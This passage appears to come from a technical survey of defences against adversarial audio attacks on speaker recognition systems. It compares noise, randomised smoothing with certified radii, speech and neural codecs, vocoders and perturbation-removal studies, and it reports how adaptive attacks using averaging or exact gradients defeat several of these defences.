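A fixed filter gives the same output every time, so an adaptive attacker can stop once a recording's score reaches the threshold θ and be sure the recording will work again. Added noise changes the score from one submission to the next, so even an adaptive attacker needs a margin above the threshold. Suppose a recording's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation τ. If their mean is exactly θ, the system accepts the recording half the time. To succeed 95% of the time, the attacker has to raise the mean to θ + 1.64τ.

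Randomness also makes it harder to find the direction in which to change the recording. FakeBob estimates the gradient by comparing the scores of 50 slightly different copies. If the defender's noise changes the scores more than the differences between the copies do, the estimate is mostly noise. Averaging reduces the error only with the square root of the number of queries, so halving the error takes four times as many queries.

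White-box attackers can average over the noise much more easily because they can run expectation over transformation (EOT) on their own computer, as they can against FeCo. Chen and colleagues found that added noise became ineffective against EOT but still limited FakeBob and SirenAttack. Kenansville got past the noise because its changes to the audio are so large.

Noise also combined better with adversarial training than smoothing did. On an adversarially trained AudioNet, noise raised accuracy under 100 steps of PGD from 53.8% to 59.2%, even though the attacker averaged over 50 draws of noise. The mean and median filters lowered that accuracy by about ten points. Noise raised accuracy under FakeBob from 85.6% to 94.7% and barely changed accuracy on ordinary speech.

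### Randomised smoothing and a disputed test

Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, tested randomised smoothing with one noisy copy of each recording instead of the usual many, because more copies brought no improvement. Their version therefore amounts to added noise. Their noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, much stronger than that used by Chang and colleagues, and they retrained the network on noisy speech to cope with it.

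An x-vector network had to identify which of 40 speakers was talking. With added noise, it was right for 98.0% of ordinary recordings and 97.7% of those attacked with the basic iterative method at ε = 0.01, five times the usual bound. Without the noise, it was wrong on every attacked recording. At ε = 0.1 the defence largely failed, and accuracy was 18.9%. Joshi and colleagues found that the noise had to be about ten times as strong as the perturbation bound.

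All these attacks took the defence into account. However, Chen and colleagues say that an earlier test, apparently this one, gave a false sense of security because it didn't deal properly with the randomness of the noise. The criticism seems fair, since Joshi and colleagues describe no averaging over several noise draws at each step of the attack. Still, an iterative attack does some averaging anyway, because the noise is fresh at each step, and a network trained on very noisy speech may well be harder to fool. Only a rerun with proper averaging would show how much of the 97.7% remains.

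A test that involves choosing among 40 voices also misses much of the loss in accuracy that noise causes on ordinary speech. In a verification test, Joshi and colleagues combined noise of half that strength with a vocoder, described below. The equal error rate on ordinary speech rose from 2.2% to 21.3%, and the vocoder alone accounted for less than one percentage point of the increase.

### A guarantee with a very small radius

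Averaging over noise also makes it possible to prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change the result. Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, did this for speaker identification. Their system stores one vector for each enrolled speaker, the average of that speaker's embeddings. For a new recording x, it computes g(x), the average embedding of many copies of x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If c₁ is the stored vector closest to g(x) and c₂ the second closest, let

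φ = 1/2 + g(x)·(c₁ − c₂) / (2‖c₁ − c₂‖).

The closest speaker then stays the same for every perturbation δ with

‖δ‖ ≤ R = σ · Φ⁻¹(φ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. If g(x) is equally far from both vectors, φ is 1/2 and the radius R is zero. As g(x) moves towards c₁, the radius grows. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows. None of the studies of mean or median filters proves anything similar.

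With the default noise of σ = 0.01, the radius reaches a few thousandths, and with stronger noise about 0.015. These numbers can't be compared directly with ε = 0.002, because ε limits the change at each sample, while ‖δ‖ is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. The recordings last three seconds and have 48,000 samples, so changing every sample by 0.002 gives

‖δ‖ = 0.002 × √48,000 ≈ 0.44.

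That is about 30 times the largest radius and 100 times a radius of 0.004. A total change of 0.004, spread evenly over the recording, alters each sample by less than one step of a 16-bit file. The Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 0 has about a twelfth of FakeBob's amplitude, but its total would still be around 0.04 on a recording of this length. The guarantee therefore covers none of the attacks discussed so far, although Korzh and colleagues found that the averaged model withstood PGD well beyond the certified radius.

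The guarantee is also statistical, because the system estimates g(x) from up to 100,000 noisy copies, which takes 120 seconds with ECAPA-TDNN. Korzh and colleagues give the chance of an error as 1 − (1 − α)^(K+1), where K is the number of enrolled speakers and α is the chance of error allowed in each estimate. With the default values, K = 1,118 and α = 0.001, the overall chance is 67%. Lowering α to 0.0001 reduces it to 11%, and they found that α had little effect on the certified results.

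Averaging raised ECAPA-TDNN's equal error rate on ordinary speech from 0.34% to 0.89%. The method can't certify speaker verification, because the proof relies on comparing two enrolled speakers.

### Speech codecs

A lossy codec saves space by discarding parts of the sound that listeners are unlikely to notice, which may include a quiet perturbation. Chen and colleagues tested seven codec settings on their i-vector system. Five used a constant bit rate, with the same number of bits for every second of audio, and two used a variable bit rate, with more bits for passages that are harder to compress. The table gives the system's accuracy under non-adaptive attacks, with the median filter for comparison.

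| Defence | Bit rate | Ordinary speech | FakeBob | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | constant | 88.6% | 87.5% | 23.3% |
| Speex | constant | 93.8% | 87.9% | 21.8% |
| AMR | constant | 96.8% | 94.2% | 15.9% |
| AAC | constant | 92.7% | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| MP3 | constant | 96.4% | 71.1% | 0.0% |
| AAC | variable | 99.8% | 34.6% | 0.0% |
| MP3 | variable | 99.6% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| Median filter, k = 7 | – | 83.9% | 71.5% | 24.5% |

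The three codecs designed for speech calls, Opus, Speex and AMR, stop more FakeBob attacks than the median filter and do less harm to ordinary speech, but they do no better than the median filter against PGD. The variable-rate codecs preserve the voice almost perfectly, but also most of the perturbation.

Variable-rate codecs protect much less well against adaptive attacks. Codecs round numbers internally, so a white-box attacker can't compute gradients through them. A common workaround is to run the real codec to measure the loss, then compute the gradient as if the codec had left the audio unchanged. With this workaround, accuracy against Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0 fell by 70.1 points for AAC and 59.8 for MP3, while the signal-to-noise ratio dropped by no more than 4.1 decibels.

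The workaround failed against constant-rate codecs when the attack limited perturbations to a fixed size. Carlini-Wagner, which has no such limit, could still reduce accuracy, but its perturbations were 18 to 20 decibels louder with MP3 and AAC. Chen and colleagues explain that the workaround fails because constant-rate codecs change the audio too much, and the output isn't aligned in time with the input.

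Black-box attacks gave the opposite result. When FakeBob's queries passed through the codec, accuracy fell by 53.3 points with constant-rate AAC and 16.9 with constant-rate MP3, but it rose with the variable-rate versions. Chen and colleagues suggest that the changing bit rate makes the scores fluctuate, which disrupts FakeBob's gradient estimates much as added noise does.

One workaround failed against constant-rate codecs, but Chen and colleagues say that a better approximation might get past them. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) shows how much this can matter in speech recognition. The study tested codecs that learn from data how to compress sound. An encoder turns the audio into vectors and replaces each with the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook. Each further codebook approximates what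 the previous ones missed, so using fewer codebooks discards more detail.

Under PGD attacks at ε = 0.001, made without knowledge of the codec, Whisper's word error rate was 38.5% with no defence, 19.2% with Opus and 8.9% with the neural codec Mimi. On the recogniser wav2vec 2.0, Opus raised the error rate from 10.1% to 16.7%, while Mimi lowered it to 5.2%. An intermediate number of codebooks generally worked best, apparently because it removed the perturbation without losing too much of the speech.

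That advantage largely disappeared when Prescott and colleagues built a better attack. It replaces each vector with a weighted average of codebook entries, giving nearer entries more weight. Unlike picking the single nearest entry, this average has a useful gradient. The attack gradually shifts the weight to the nearest entry, and the final test uses the real codec. The older workaround, which treated the codec as if it changed nothing, had made the defence look stronger than it was. The constant-rate codecs in speaker recognition may also be weaker than they appear.

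### Generative cleaning

Generative methods use a neural network trained on clean speech to rebuild the recording, in the hope of removing the perturbation. The best generative defence that Joshi and colleagues tested was a vocoder, which generates a new waveform from the recording's spectrogram. They attacked it in two ways. The first attack treated the vocoder as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient, the same workaround used for codecs. The second used the vocoder's parameters to compute exact gradients through it. The table gives accuracy on the 40-speaker task.

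| Attack | No defence | Vocoder, approximate gradients | Vocoder, exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.5% | 97.0% |
| Basic iterative method, ε = 0.0001 | 83.4% | 99.4% | 94.7% |
| Basic iterative method, ε = 0.001 | 2.3% | 99.7% | 36.4% |
| Basic iterative method, ε = 0.01 | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 1.4% | 98.8% | 37.5% |

The vocoder looks close to perfect against attacks that use approximate gradients, even after 100 steps of the basic iterative method, but it fails at half the usual perturbation bound when the attacker has exact gradients. The recogniser takes a spectrogram similar to the vocoder's input, so the vocoder has to preserve much of what the recogniser uses. An attacker who can compute gradients through both can exploit that.

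A variational autoencoder, which compresses the spectrogram and rebuilds it, showed the same pattern. Its accuracy at ε = 0.001 fell from 67.2% with approximate gradients to 35.3% with exact ones. Adding noise before the vocoder restored accuracy to 86.7% at ε = 0.01 with exact gradients, but noise alone reached 97.7%, so the vocoder did not help there.

In speaker verification, the vocoder raised the equal error rate on ordinary speech only slightly, from 2.2% to 3.1%. But under attack by the basic iterative method at ε = 0.001 with exact gradients, the rate was 50% with or without the vocoder.

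Diffusion models add random noise and remove it in many steps. A white-box attack is still possible, but it takes more computation because the attacker has to average over the randomness and compute gradients through every step. Even without such an attack, the model doesn't fully restore the speaker's identity when it rebuilds the audio, as Bai and colleagues showed with their diffusion-based detector.

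### What it takes to remove a perturbation completely

Most defences are designed only to stop the perturbation from changing the decision. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* examines whether someone can remove the perturbation and recover the original recording, and how the answer depends on how much they know.

The methods tested without knowledge of the attack, including the median filter, weakened its effect on speaker recognition, but they degraded the audio and couldn't restore the original speech. With access to the attacker's algorithm, the researchers could train a network on pairs of original and attacked recordings. This network removed much of the perturbation if the attacker had generated it with a single trained network, but hardly any if the attacker had optimised it separately for each recording, as PGD does. A likely reason is that the attacker's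 network leaves similar traces in every recording, which the defender's network can learn to recognise.

The researchers could remove the perturbation almost completely only when they trained the network that adds it together with the network that removes it. A bank can't expect an attacker to cooperate in this way, but joint training makes sense for privacy. People can add such perturbations to their own speech so that strangers' software can't identify them, and a matching remover would let a trusted recipient restore the original. In this case smoothing is an attack on the speaker's privacy, so its weakness against carefully optimised perturbations helps the speaker.

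### The methods side by side

The table summarises the main results, with figures for ordinary speech in the last column. Percentages are accuracy unless marked otherwise, and only rows from the same system are comparable.

| Method | Test | Best non-adaptive result | Adaptive result | Cost to genuine speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter, k = 17 | Chen and colleagues, i-vector | 96.8%, but 0% under 100-step PGD | Most attacks tested improve | 99.8% to 98.1% |
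| Median filter, k = 7 | Chen and colleagues, i-vector | 77.1%, but 24.5% under 100-step PGD | All attacks tested improve | 99.8% to 83.9% |
| Added noise | Chen and colleagues, i-vector | 95.4%, and 81.2% under 100-step PGD | Fails against white-box averaging, still limits FakeBob | 99.8% to 89.2% |
| AMR codec | Chen and colleagues, i-vector | 94.8%, but 15.9% under 100-step PGD | Resists approximate gradients, better ones untested | 99.8% to 96.8% |
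| Added noise, σ = 0.002 | *Defending against FakeBob Adversarial Attacks*, GMM | FakeBob success rate of 33.5% | FakeBob success rate of 5.2% when resubmitted | Equal error rate 6.2% to 7.1% |
| Added noise, σ = 0.2 | Joshi and colleagues, x-vector | Not tested | 97.7% at ε = 0.01, apparently without averaging | 100% to 98.0% |
| Vocoder | Joshi and colleagues, x-vector | Not tested | 36.4% at ε = 0.001 with exact gradients | Equal error rate 2.2% to 3.1% |
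| Certified averaging, σ = 0.01 | Korzh and colleagues, ECAPA-TDNN | Covered by the proof | Proof holds for a total change of a few thousandths | Equal error rate 0.34% to 0.89% |
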